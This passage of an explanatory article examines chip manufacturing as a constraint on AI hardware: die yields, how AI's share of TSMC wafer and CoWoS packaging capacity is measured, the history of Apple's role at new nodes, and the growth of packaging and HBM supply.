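# Chip production as a limit on AI hardware: the share of capacity that goes to AI chips and how fast TSMC can expand

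## How AI chips are made and how their share of capacity is counted

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip for training and running AI models. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and others include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. These companies design their chips but own no factories to make them, so they pay a foundry, a firm that makes chips to other firms' designs. For nearly all advanced accelerators, that foundry is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC uses the same production lines to make phone and laptop processors for Apple, Qualcomm and other designers.

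All chips begin as a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines build dozens or hundreds of identical circuits on it at once, and a saw then cuts it into rectangular pieces called dies. Capacity is measured in wafers. TSMC sorts its factories, or fabs, by how many 300 mm wafers they can process a month: about 10,000 for the smallest class, about 25,000 for the middle one and more than 100,000 for the largest. Each production line uses a particular process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. N5, N3 and N2 are TSMC's 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre families. Smaller numbers mean newer nodes, and the newest nodes in volume production are called the leading edge.

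A foundry can make more AI chips by processing more wafers or by giving AI customers a larger share of its current wafers and phone makers a smaller one. Reassigning wafers is quicker, because a new fab takes years, but it can continue only while there are wafers left to reassign. How many are left depends on the share AI chips already use. That share varies widely depending on what is counted, because of what each accelerator uses along the supply chain.

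### From design to finished package

Blackwell, the GPU generation that made up most of Nvidia's output by late 2025, is a good example of how AI chips are made. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Computex trade fair in Taipei that the architecture and the industrial effort around it had taken three years, according to the transcript *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025* (2025). He also showed a film of the manufacturing, which begins with a blank wafer at TSMC. The wafer goes through hundreds of steps, many of them lithography, in which light prints the circuit pattern layer by layer.

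Processing a wafer takes months. When TSMC was preparing its 3-nanometre node, its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that mass production would start in the second half of 2022 but that revenue would appear only in the first quarter of 2023, because the wafers take so long to come out. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which reported the remark, noted that TSMC books revenue when it ships. Chips can therefore arrive a quarter or more after production starts.

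Manufacturers then test and dice the wafers to separate the good dies from the bad. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates AI chip production, allows one to four weeks for this.

Besides the processor die, an AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sit next to the die and supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Packaging cannot begin until these stacks are available. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists three memory suppliers: SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. According to Asia Business Daily (2026), Huang said in June 2026 that the same three companies supply the newer HBM4 for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

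TSMC packages processor dies and memory stacks together using a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Machines set them side by side on an interposer, a silicon wafer that carries the wiring between them. In Nvidia's film, one interposer wafer holds 32 Blackwell dies and 128 HBM stacks. Each finished accelerator has two dies, so the wafer yields at most 16 accelerators with eight stacks each. TSMC shares this work with two specialist packaging firms, SPIL and Amkor. Epoch AI estimates that CoWoS, final assembly and testing together take about eight weeks. During testing, the Taiwanese company KYEC runs each Blackwell for several hours in an oven at 125 °C. Foxconn then mounts the chips that pass these tests on circuit boards with more than 10,000 other components. The partners have changed little for Vera Rubin, and Nvidia again names TSMC, SPIL and KYEC among them.

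Turning a finished wafer into a finished accelerator takes nine to twelve weeks. Including the months in the fab before that, the whole process takes about half a year on existing production lines. Nvidia has to order that far ahead without knowing how much it will sell, and its annual report lists long lead times combined with wrong demand forecasts as a risk that has already caused mismatches between supply and demand.

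### How many dies fit on a wafer

A round wafer holds fewer rectangular dies than its area suggests. The simplest count divides the wafer's area by the die's, which ignores the unusable strip along the rim, as the University of North Dakota's *Chip Manufacturing Process (Cont.)*, a set of lecture notes, warns. A common correction subtracts the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die:

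dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The second term approximates the number of dies that the edge cuts off. The formula is a rule of thumb. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) compares several such formulas with exact counts and provides coefficients to make them fit better across die sizes and shapes.

Nvidia's H100, from the generation before Blackwell, has a die of about 814 mm². Dividing the wafer's area by the die's area gives 86.8, and subtracting 23.4 for dies lost at the edge leaves about 63 candidate dies. For a phone processor of about 105 mm², the same calculation gives 673.2 minus 65.0, or about 608. The edge loss is more than a quarter of the total for the GPU and about a tenth for the phone chip. Epoch AI also excludes a 3 mm rim of the wafer, which would reduce the GPU count to about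 60.

GPU dies cannot get much bigger than this because a lithography machine exposes one rectangular field at a time. *CATCH* (2025), a paper on the cost of multi-die chips, gives the standard field size as 33 × 26 mm, or 858 mm². Nvidia wanted Blackwell to be larger than one field, so it joined two dies of nearly the maximum size, according to the technology blog youngju.dev (2026).

### Why large dies suffer more from defects

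The 63 and the 608 are only candidates. Yield is the fraction of them that work well enough to sell. If defects fall on the wafer at random, with D of them per square centimetre on average, the chance that a die of area S escapes them all is

yield ≈ e^(−D × S)

At a defect density (D) of 0.1 defects per cm², the 8.14 cm² GPU die has 0.81 defects on average, and 44% of these dies have no defects. The phone die covers about 1 cm², and 90% of these dies have no defects.

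| | GPU die, 814 mm² | Phone processor, 105 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate dies per wafer | 63 | 608 |
| Free of defects at 0.1 per cm² | 44% | 90% |
| Defect-free dies per wafer | 28 | 547 |

The GPU die is almost eight times as large as the phone die, but a wafer yields almost twenty times as many defect-free phone dies as GPU dies. At $17,500 per 5-nanometre wafer, Epoch AI's middle estimate, the wafer cost is about $625 per defect-free GPU die and about $32 per defect-free phone die.

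Real defects tend to cluster, which helps a little, since five defects on one die spoil only one die. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for multi-die chips, therefore uses

yield = (1 + DS/c)^(−c)

where a small c means strong clustering and a very large c brings back the exponential formula. With c = 3 the GPU's yield rises from 44% to 49%, while the phone chip's hardly moves. For a 510 mm² die on TSMC's older 7-nanometre process, at 0.09 defects per cm², *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) puts the yield at around 60%.

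A die with a defect can still be usable. A GPU consists largely of copies of one processing block, so the maker can switch off a faulty copy and sell the chip with the rest working. The full H100 design has 144 such blocks, and the main server version has 132 of them switched on. Cost models account for this by calculating yield block by block, and *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) then gives an "effective yield" that includes the effect of spare cores.

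In the example above, 44% of GPU dies have no defect and another 36% have exactly one. A design that could survive any single defect would make 80% of its dies saleable, or about 51 per wafer instead of 28. Actual yields are lower where a part has no spare and higher where chips tolerate several defects. Epoch AI assumes yields of 50 to 85% for dies at advanced nodes, with lower yields for larger dies. These are outsiders' estimates, and any error in them carries over into every estimate of how many wafers AI chips use.

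Packaging causes further losses, and a failed package wastes the good dies and memory in it, so makers test dies before joining them. If 70% of dies worked and Nvidia paired them untested, about half of all pairs would contain a bad die, and each of those pairs would waste eight stacks of scarce memory. With tested dies, Epoch AI puts packaging yield at 95 to 99% for the older form of CoWoS and somewhat lower for the more complex form that Blackwell needs.

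Epoch AI turns chip counts into wafer counts by running this arithmetic backwards:

processor wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

A Blackwell-like accelerator has two 814 mm² dies. One processor wafer carries enough dies for 31.5 accelerators, and one packaging (interposer) wafer holds 16. At a die yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 95%, a million accelerators need about 48,000 processor wafers and 66,000 packaging wafers. They therefore need more packaging wafers than processor wafers, although TSMC's packaging lines can handle far fewer wafers than its processor lines.

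### Five ways to count AI's share

"AI's share of chip production" can mean its share of the wafers at one node, the wafers at several nodes, the foundry's revenue, packaging capacity, or buyers' spending on HBM. A hypothetical foundry shows how much these shares can differ. Suppose it processes a million wafers in one month and runs a packaging line, and its AI customers buy memory elsewhere.

| | Total | For AI chips | AI's share |
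|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm wafers, at $20,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 5 nm wafers, at $16,000 | 150,000 | 40,000 | 27% |
| 3 and 5 nm wafers together | 250,000 | 50,000 | 20% |
| Older wafers, at $4,000 | 750,000 | 0 | 0% |
| All wafers | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5% |
| Packaging wafers, at $15,000 | 50,000 | 45,000 | 90% |
| Foundry revenue, packaging included | $8.15 billion | $1.52 billion | 19% |
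| HBM, from memory makers | $3.00 billion | $2.55 billion | 85% |

All the figures in the right-hand column are correct. AI takes 5% of this foundry's wafers and 90% of its packaging, and both figures describe the same chips. Real shares differ almost as much. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 AI took about 10% of 3- to 5-nanometre wafers and 87% of CoWoS capacity.

The measures also change for different reasons. If every AI customer in the example moved its designs from 5 to 3 nanometres and the totals stayed the same, AI's share of 3-nanometre wafers would rise from 10% to 50%, while its share of the two nodes together would stay at 20%. A price rise for AI customers would increase AI's share of revenue even if no more chips were made. The share at a single node is the most relevant measure of whether phone makers' wafers could go to AI, because a line set up for one node cannot simply switch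 to another.

TSMC does not publish how many wafers each customer takes, but it does report each node's share of its wafer revenue. In the fourth quarter of 2025, 3-nanometre wafers brought in 28% of that revenue, or $8.01 billion. Epoch AI estimates the number of 3-nanometre wafers by dividing the $8.01 billion by an estimated price per wafer. A price of $20,000 gives about 400,000 wafers for the quarter, and Epoch AI's price range of $17,000 to $22,000 gives between about 364,000 and 471,000. SemiAnalysis made its own estimate of 385,000. Epoch AI also estimates the number of AI chips, mainly from what companies report about their sales and inventories.

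Epoch AI's count of AI chips covers those designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It leaves out other designers, including Meta, Microsoft and Huawei, and counts only accelerators, not the ordinary processors and networking chips used alongside them in data centres. The rest of the total goes into a row labelled "Other", which combines Apple's and Qualcomm's wafers with untracked AI chips, idle capacity and error, so it doesn't measure spare capacity. CoWoS is also only one kind of advanced packaging. SemiAnalysis considers Intel's EMIB-T the most credible alternative for large accelerators and expects Google to use it for a future TPU.

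A chip that Nvidia sells in April was made from a wafer processed in the previous quarter or earlier, so an analyst has to decide which quarter's production to compare it with. In its main method, Epoch AI counts back 10 weeks from the sale, to when the wafer leaves the fab. In a separate analysis, it counted back 16 weeks, to when TSMC was making the dies, and estimated that AI chips used about 12% of advanced wafers in 2025 instead of 10%. Part of the difference arises because production was growing, so the earlier period had fewer wafers in total and the same AI chips made up a larger share of them.

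### Growth in wafers, share and computing power per wafer

The amount of AI computing power that leaves the factories in a year is the number of wafers, times the fraction of them that go to AI chips, times the computing power that each of those wafers yields. Growth factors multiply in the same way:

growth in AI computing power produced = growth in total wafers × growth in AI's share of them × growth in computing power per wafer

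This is true by definition as long as all three terms refer to the same wafers. A revenue share or a packaging share therefore does not belong in a formula about processor wafers. Newer nodes, better designs and higher yields all raise the last term.

Suppose that in one year total wafers grow by 20%, AI's share goes from 10% to 15%, and each AI wafer yields 30% more computing power. The total computing power of the AI chips produced then grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.3, or 2.34. The larger share contributes a factor of 1.5, almost as much as the other two factors combined (1.56).

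Unlike the other two sources of growth, AI's rising share of capacity has a fixed limit of 100%. Starting from 10%, it can contribute at most a factor of ten, and from 50%, a factor of two. If the share doubled every year from 10%, it would reach 100% in a little over three years. The practical limit is lower, because AI data centres also need leading-edge processors and networking chips that do not count as accelerators, and because phone makers will pay to keep some of their wafers. Once the share stops rising, the growth factor in the example falls from 2.34 to 1.56 a year, even if the foundry keeps expanding at the same rate.

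The same identity applies to packaging wafers, using packaging totals and shares. If AI customers already take 90% of a foundry's packaging capacity, giving them the rest increases their supply by only 11%. Each accelerator needs a processor die, space on an interposer and memory stacks, so even a tenfold reserve of processor wafers can be used only as fast as packaging and memory output grow.

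## Up to 2022: phone chips filled the newest production lines

In 2022, AI chips used very few of the wafers from TSMC's newest production lines. Phone makers bought most of them. Apple was the largest buyer, and its orders had shaped TSMC's expansion for almost a decade.

### How Apple became the first customer at each node

Apple designed its own phone processors from 2010, but they were made by Samsung, which was becoming its main rival in phones, so Apple began looking for another manufacturer. Jeff Williams, Apple's chief operating officer, later recalled wanting leading-edge technology in the volumes normal for established technology (Taipei Times, 2017). If TSMC, the manufacturer Apple chose, had failed to deliver, Apple would have had no processors for that year's phones. "You can not double plan the kind of volumes that we do," Williams said (MacRumors, *Apple's Jeff Williams Speaks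 About Artificial Intelligence and More*, 2017).

TSMC took a risk in 2013 by committing about $10 billion to 20-nanometre capacity for one customer, Apple. According to *Apple-TSMC*, a SemiAnalysis history of the partnership (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Apple suggested cutting TSMC's dividend to pay for the fabs. TSMC borrowed instead. The first processor from those lines went into iPhones in 2014, but a year later Samsung won more than 60% of the orders for the next one. TSMC responded by speeding up its 10-nanometre node, and since 2016 it has made all of Apple's main processors.

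Apple releases new iPhones every autumn and sells around 200 million a year. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, TSMC knew Apple's orders three years in advance, so it could start building a fab with a buyer already lined up. TSMC planned volume production at 5 nanometres for the first half of 2020, in time for Apple's launch of its first 5-nanometre processor that September. One drawback was seasonal demand, which TSMC lists among the risks of relying on a few large customers.

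Kundojjala and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that Apple's yearly spending at TSMC rose from $2 billion in 2014 to $24 billion in 2025, or about 25% a year. Apple's share of TSMC's revenue was 9% in 2014, 25% at its peak and 20% in 2025. TSMC doesn't name its largest customer in its reports, but it does give that customer's share of revenue, which was 23% in 2019, 25% in 2020, 26% in 2021 and 23% in 2022. If the customer is Apple, as observers widely believe, the true peak was slightly above SemiAnalysis's estimate. The customer's share fell in 2022 because TSMC's total revenue grew faster than the customer's payments, which rose by 31% to about $17.3 billion, according to Taipei Times (2023). By 2025 Nvidia was close to overtaking Apple, or had already done so in some quarters.

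Apple's share was much higher at new nodes. Kundojjala and colleagues put it above 50% at every TSMC node launch since 20 nanometres, and near 100% at some. 9to5Mac's *5nm chips* (2021) reported a forecast by the market research firm Counterpoint that Apple would take more than half of all 5-nanometre chips in 2021, and Qualcomm around a quarter. Counterpoint expected 5-nanometre wafers to make up only 5% of the 300 mm wafers that foundries shipped worldwide that year.

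### Why phone processors suited a new node

Phone processors are small, which matters most on a new process, when defects are common. In December 2019, when 5-nanometre production was still at the trial stage, TSMC reported an average yield of 80% for a test chip of only about 18 mm². Cutress (2019), in *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*, calculated from this that there were about 1.27 defects per cm², which would give a 100 mm² phone processor a yield of 32%. By August 2020 the defect density had fallen to between 0.10 and 0.11 per cm², according to Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*.

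The table applies both densities to the phone and GPU dies from the previous section. It uses the yield formula for clustered defects, with c = 3.

| | Phone processor, 105 mm² | GPU die, 814 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Free of defects at 1.27 per cm² (December 2019) | 33% | 1% |
| Defect-free dies per wafer | 202 | fewer than 1 |
| Free of defects at 0.10 per cm² (August 2020) | 90% | 49% |
| Defect-free dies per wafer | 548 | 31 |

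Over eight months of improvement, the number of good phone dies rose 2.7-fold and the number of good GPU dies rose more than 40-fold. At the start, the average GPU die had ten defects, so spare processing blocks would have saved few GPUs. Apple could therefore begin buying wafers when a GPU maker would have got almost no working chips from them.

Apple's early orders also helped reduce defects. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* (2025), TSMC says defects fall fastest with high production volume and a variety of products, because engineers find and correct problems sooner. Phone makers could also spread the cost of designing for a new process over a very large number of chips.

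### GPUs arrived later and needed few wafers

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs reached the 7- and 5-nanometre families more than a year after Apple's phone processors.

| Process family | First Apple phone processor | First Nvidia data-centre GPU | Gap between announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | A12, September 2018 | A100, May 2020 | 20 months |
| 5 nm | A14, September 2020 | H100, March 2022 | 18 months |

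Nvidia skipped 10 nanometres altogether. Its V100 used a 12-nanometre process in 2017, the year Apple moved to 10.

Large dies remained hard to make even on a mature process. Nvidia switched on only 108 of the A100's 128 processing blocks (about 84%), compared with about 95% of the V100's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers*.

Moving to each node late also made it easier for AI chipmakers to get wafers. TSMC usually builds a new fab for a new node and keeps the old one running, as Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* (2026) explains. When Apple moved its newest processors to the next node, capacity opened up on lines that Apple's orders had paid for and where TSMC had already reduced defects. At Fab 18, TSMC's main site for 5 and 3 nanometres, the number of customers grew from four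 in 2020 to 45 in 2025, by SemiAnalysis's count. While AI chips stayed a node behind, their makers rarely had to outbid Apple for the same wafers, but that changed when the chips moved to 3 nanometres.

Data-centre GPUs were also a small business compared with phones. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimated that in early 2023 Nvidia was making the equivalent of about a million A100s a year, which took roughly 20,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis estimated that Apple's chips already needed about 19,000 wafers a month in 2013, although on older nodes.

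### The argument for a hundredfold increase

In an essay for a forecasting contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost was very unlikely by 2043, partly because the world might not be able to make enough chips. But they wrote that the world made about 2 million leading-edge (5-nanometre) wafers in 2022, and that Nvidia had perhaps 0.5% of leading-edge production. They concluded that moving production away from iPhones, laptops and other products could, in theory, raise Nvidia's output about a hundredfold.

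Their footnotes show how they reached these numbers:

- **World output:** A rumour from April 2022 put TSMC's 5-nanometre production at 150,000 wafers a month. Samsung reportedly made 60,000 a month at 5 and 7 nanometres combined, and they assumed that half were 5-nanometre. Together that gives 180,000 a month, or 2.16 million a year.
- **Nvidia's wafers:** They divided data-centre revenue of about $16 billion a year by a price of about $16,000 per GPU to get a million GPUs, and assumed 50 usable GPUs per wafer.
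- **Nvidia's share:** 20,000 out of 2 million is 1%. Nvidia's GPUs came from both 5- and 7-nanometre lines, so they doubled the total to 4 million, which gives 0.5%.

A hundredfold increase from 20,000 wafers would be 2 million, which is all the 5-nanometre wafers in the estimate but only half of the combined total. A buyer with 0.5% of that total could in principle grow two hundredfold.

TSMC's accounts suggest that the estimated world total was too high. TSMC reported revenue of $75.88 billion in 2022. The 5-nanometre family brought in 26% of that, or about $19.7 billion. At Epoch AI's middle estimate of $17,500 a wafer, that is about 1.1 million wafers, well below the 1.8 million the rumour implies. With Samsung's assumed 360,000, the world total would be about 1.5 million, and Nvidia's 20,000 would be 1.3% of it instead of 1%.

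Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also checked their total by counting EUV machines, the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. They estimated that one machine could handle about 60,000 finished wafers a year, and that half of the world's 150 machines could supply about 2 million. But 75 machines at that rate would supply 4.5 million, so the check doesn't support the total as closely as they thought. They fairly described the 0.5% as very rough and probably right to within a factor of ten. These corrections don't change the basic finding that data-centre GPUs used around 1% of the newest wafers.

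Nvidia as a whole used far more, because it also sold graphics chips for gaming. Counterpoint forecast that in 2021 Nvidia would take 21% of the wafers for 7-nanometre chips and smartphones only 35%, according to iThinkDifferent. Some of the capacity for more AI chips could therefore have come from Nvidia's own gaming orders.

### What reallocation would have required

If TSMC and Samsung had given Nvidia all 2 million wafers, they would have produced 100 million GPUs a year, at 50 usable GPUs per wafer. An H100 needs five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (NVIDIA, 2022), so memory makers would have had to supply 500 million stacks a year, compared with 5 million for the million GPUs that Nvidia was actually making.

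Packaging capacity would have fallen just as far short. If each GPU and its memory sit on an interposer the size of two lithography fields (1,716 mm²), about 25 interposers fit on a wafer, so 100 million GPUs need 4 million packaging wafers. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate TSMC's CoWoS revenue at $8.4 billion to $9.6 billion even in 2025. At an assumed $15,000 per wafer, that corresponds to only about 600,000 wafers.

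A cancelled iPhone order would have freed processor wafers, but no CoWoS packaging capacity and no high-bandwidth memory. Apple's phone processors use a different packaging method, called InFO, which puts ordinary memory on top of the processor to keep the phone thin. TSMC runs InFO and CoWoS on separate lines.

A GPU also has to be designed for the production line that makes it. The A100 was a 7-nanometre design, so Nvidia could not simply order it from a 5-nanometre line. To use that line, Nvidia needed the H100, which it designed for a customised version of the 5-nanometre process and did not announce until March 2022.

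Apple could not easily leave TSMC. SemiAnalysis estimates that moving its chips to another foundry would have cost $2 billion to $5 billion in redesign and testing, followed by two to three years of inferior products. Nvidia could afford to bid high for wafers, since each brought it about $800,000 in revenue on the figures above. Apple would also have paid a lot to keep its wafers, because each one yields processors for more than 500 iPhones, and it cannot sell the phones without them.

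Advance orders would have slowed the change further. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote in a footnote that adding even one quarter's worth of GPU production would take serious negotiation with TSMC, then a wait while it switched capacity over. They expected an order of about 10 million GPUs to require a new fab, either for the GPUs or for the products they displaced. That order would be only ten times Nvidia's yearly output at the time and would use about a tenth of their figure of 2 million wafers. By their reckoning, TSMC could give AI chips priority, but other customers would be left waiting years for new factories well before GPU output rose a hundredfold.

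### A larger share can be gained only once

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also projected demand to 2042. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had grown about ninefold in five and a half years, or roughly 50% a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $36 trillion a year by 2042 and take about 50 million wafers, 25 times the 5-nanometre output they started from. They called this scenario aggressive. It also assumes that revenue per wafer changes little, from $800,000 in 2023 to $720,000 in 2042. If customers paid more for the greater computing power of each new generation, the same revenue would take fewer wafers.

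Going from 20,000 wafers to 50 million is a 2,500-fold increase. Reallocation could supply a factor of 100 if AI chips took every wafer, and new fabs would have to supply the remaining factor of 25. Over 20 years, the rising share would add about 26% a year and the new fabs about 17%, which compound to 48%. Once AI chips had all the wafers, their share could not rise further, so keeping up the same growth would require total wafer output to rise by 48% a year instead of 17%.

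If total output stayed the same and AI's use of wafers had room to grow a hundredfold, that room would last a little over eleven years at 50% growth a year and less than seven if AI's use doubled every year.

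## 2023 to 2026: packaging and memory as the scarce parts

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months cloud companies and AI developers wanted far more GPUs than Nvidia could deliver. The shortage was in CoWoS packaging rather than wafers, since data-centre GPUs used only around 1% of the newest wafers. TSMC had used CoWoS in volume production since 2012, according to 李 (2026), in *日月光投控成長加速中 旗下矽品CoWoS、CPO背後共同貴人*, but few products needed it. Even at the end of 2023, the CoWoS lines could handle only about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month.

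About 25 H100-sized interposers fit on one packaging wafer, so if all 14,500 wafers a month had carried H100s, they would have produced about 360,000 GPUs. At 50 usable dies per processor wafer, those GPUs would have needed about 7,250 processor wafers, or about 8% of TSMC's monthly 5-nanometre output as estimated from its 2022 revenue. With more processor wafers, Nvidia would have had more dies than could be packaged.

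The shortage continued after the first wave of orders. In October 2024, TechPowerUp reported that demand for CoWoS far exceeded supply, although TSMC was doubling capacity in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and HBM were still the main limits on AI chip output in 2025, when AI chips used around 90% of both.

### How CoWoS works

A stack of HBM exchanges data with the processor over more than a thousand parallel connections. The wires on an ordinary circuit board are too coarse for that many, so CoWoS puts a layer of much finer wiring under the chips.

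1. TSMC makes the interposer. It etches deep, narrow holes into a blank silicon wafer, fills them with copper so that signals and power can pass through, and builds several layers of wiring on top.
2. Machines place tested processor dies and memory stacks on the wafer, each on thousands of microscopic solder bumps, and heat bonds them to the wiring.
3. Resin fills the gaps and surrounds the chips. TSMC then grinds the back of the wafer down until the copper shows and adds larger solder bumps there.
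4. A saw cuts the wafer into separate packages. TSMC or a partner mounts each one on a substrate, a small multi-layer board that spreads the connections far enough apart for a normal circuit board, then adds a lid and tests the result.

For Blackwell, TSMC uses a version that replaces most of the silicon with a moulded layer, with small silicon bridges only where chips need dense wiring between them.

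Packaging also depends on its own suppliers. The market research firm TrendForce found that the CoWoS shortage had spread to production equipment, substrates and packaging materials. According to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), Nvidia saw this early and reserved large amounts of CoWoS capacity, HBM, substrates and the special glass cloth used in them. Google was slower to secure some components, and the missing parts limited its output.

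Even perfect yields would raise CoWoS output by only about 2%. Chen (2026) reported in May that fewer than 2% of packages were failing (*TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*).

### Larger packages mean fewer per wafer

Chip designers keep enlarging their packages to fit more processor dies and memory. The number of packages that fit on a packaging wafer fell from about 25 for the H100 to 16 for Blackwell. By April 2026, TSMC was making packages the size of 5.5 lithography fields, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026). Each covers about 4,700 mm², so a wafer holds nine if they are square. TSMC plans packages of 14 fields by 2028, with around ten processor dies and 20 HBM stacks. Each would cover about 12,000 mm², so a wafer would hold three.

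Larger packages can cancel out a large expansion in packaging capacity when output is counted in accelerators. If every customer went from 16 packages per wafer to nine in a year when packaging capacity grew by 86%, the number of accelerators would rise by only 4%. Their combined computing power would rise much more, because each package would contain more silicon. Three of the planned 14-field packages would carry about 30 processor dies, almost as many as the 32 on a Blackwell wafer. The number of processor dies is therefore a better measure of packaging capacity than the number of accelerators.

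Larger packages also waste more of the wafer. Nine packages of 5.5 fields each cover about 60% of it, while three packages of 14 fields each cover 51%. TSMC is developing a replacement called CoPoS that uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gives mid-2027 as the target for pilot production and 2028 to 2029 for full production, so CoPoS could not ease the shortage in 2026.

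### CoWoS capacity has grown about ninefold in three years

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures below are outside estimates. Epoch AI took those for 2023 to 2025 from TrendForce and from a list by Nenni in *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*. The 2026 figure is an estimate by institutional investors that TrendForce reported in June 2026.

| End of year | Wafers a month | Midpoint | Growth in midpoint |
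|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 14,500 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 37,500 | 159% |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 70,000 | 87% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 120,000–140,000 | 130,000 | 86% |

The midpoint grows ninefold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2026, slightly more than doubling each year on average. The ranges are wide enough that growth in 2026 could be anywhere from 60% to 115%.

At its symposium in Taiwan in May 2026, TSMC forecast that its CoWoS packaging capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, TrendForce reported. Growth of 80% a year would multiply capacity by about 19 over those five years, and by 10.5 over the four years from 2022 to 2026. TSMC expected demand for AI accelerator wafers to grow 11-fold over the same four years. Packaging capacity therefore roughly kept pace with demand but never got ahead of it, which helps explain how a shortage could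 persist despite such fast expansion.

Analysts mostly underestimated the expansion. Nenni's list gave 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month for 2026. In June 2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, expected only 88,000 by the end of 2026, assuming growth would slow to 26%. The later estimate of 130,000 is almost 50% higher than the DIGITIMES forecast. At least one forecast, reported by TechPowerUp in October 2024, was somewhat too high, at 80,000 for 2025.

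In *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, Chen (2026) reported market talk that output would reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027. This fits TSMC's plan, as TrendForce describes it, to expand by over 60% by 2027. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a weaker source that summarizes Taiwanese press coverage, gives 260,000 by 2028. On these numbers, growth would slow from 86% in 2026 to about 54% in 2027 and 30% in 2028.

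### Why packaging lines can expand faster than fabs

The wiring on an interposer is much coarser than the circuits on a leading-edge processor, so a CoWoS line needs no EUV machines. Equipment suppliers cited by TrendForce say that each EUV machine costs more than $150 million, and that packaging therefore needs less capital per unit of capacity. Packaging equipment also arrives fairly quickly: in July 2026 Chen gave lead times of at least seven to nine months, so machines TSMC ordered then would arrive between February and April 2027 at the earliest. By contrast, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, allows more than five years to develop a new process node, prepare the capacity and reach high volume.

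The difference shows in TSMC's spending. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company set its capital budget for the year at $60 billion to $64 billion. Advanced process technologies get 70 to 80% of that. Packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined get another 10 to 20%, or about $6 billion to $13 billion. Wei said TSMC moves money within the budget to whatever is holding up production, which by July included testers because some new products need more testing.

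CoWoS capacity also started from a very small base. Going from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month in 2026 adds 60,000, less than the full capacity of one of TSMC's largest fabs. In its *World Fab Forecast*, the industry association SEMI expects the world's total installed fab capacity to grow by only 5% in 2026 and 6% in 2027, but that total includes many older fabs making chips for which demand is flat.

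Fast delivery helps only if TSMC orders in time. Chen wrote in July that equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to decide how to divide its orders among them and feared the wait would make deliveries late.

### Other packaging firms and Intel

Outside firms can package some of the chips TSMC makes. The investors' estimate for 2026 includes another 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of new capacity at these firms, which would bring the industry's total close to 200,000 and give the outside firms about 30% of it. The most important are SPIL, a subsidiary of the Taiwanese group ASE, and the American firm Amkor. Nvidia turned to Amkor to package H200 GPUs when it seemed that the US government would license their export to China, according to Chiam, Xie and Wang's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026).

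SPIL made a profit of NT$20.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and 李 names CoWoS work as its main source of growth. But these firms had little capacity to spare. ASE's chief operating officer, Tien Wu, told shareholders in June that AI had suddenly used up all the capacity the company had prepared over several years, according to DIGITIMES's *日月光吳田玉：AI一口氣塞爆產能 鬆口封測漲價有3層考量* (2026).

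Intel offers a different technology, EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge). It sets small pieces of silicon into the substrate only where neighbouring chips need dense wiring, so a full interposer is unnecessary. The loss from fitting large rectangles onto round wafers therefore matters much less. Chiam and colleagues report that Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU programmes are adopting EMIB to different degrees. TrendForce sees Intel's factories in the United States as part of the attraction.

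When an analyst asked in July whether EMIB-T, the newest version of Intel's EMIB packaging, was a threat, Wei welcomed it. Most of TSMC's business is in wafers, and advanced packaging brought in slightly more than 10% of its revenue in 2025, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC would lose little packaging revenue and might sell more wafers, because an accelerator that Intel packages can still contain processor dies from TSMC. Customers can't switch at once because they settle most chip designs one to three years in advance, TrendForce notes.

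### High-bandwidth memory takes wafers from ordinary memory

An HBM stack typically contains eight or twelve memory dies, with copper connections running through them. The dies are a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones, laptops and servers. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make both HBM and ordinary DRAM, and can shift wafers between them.

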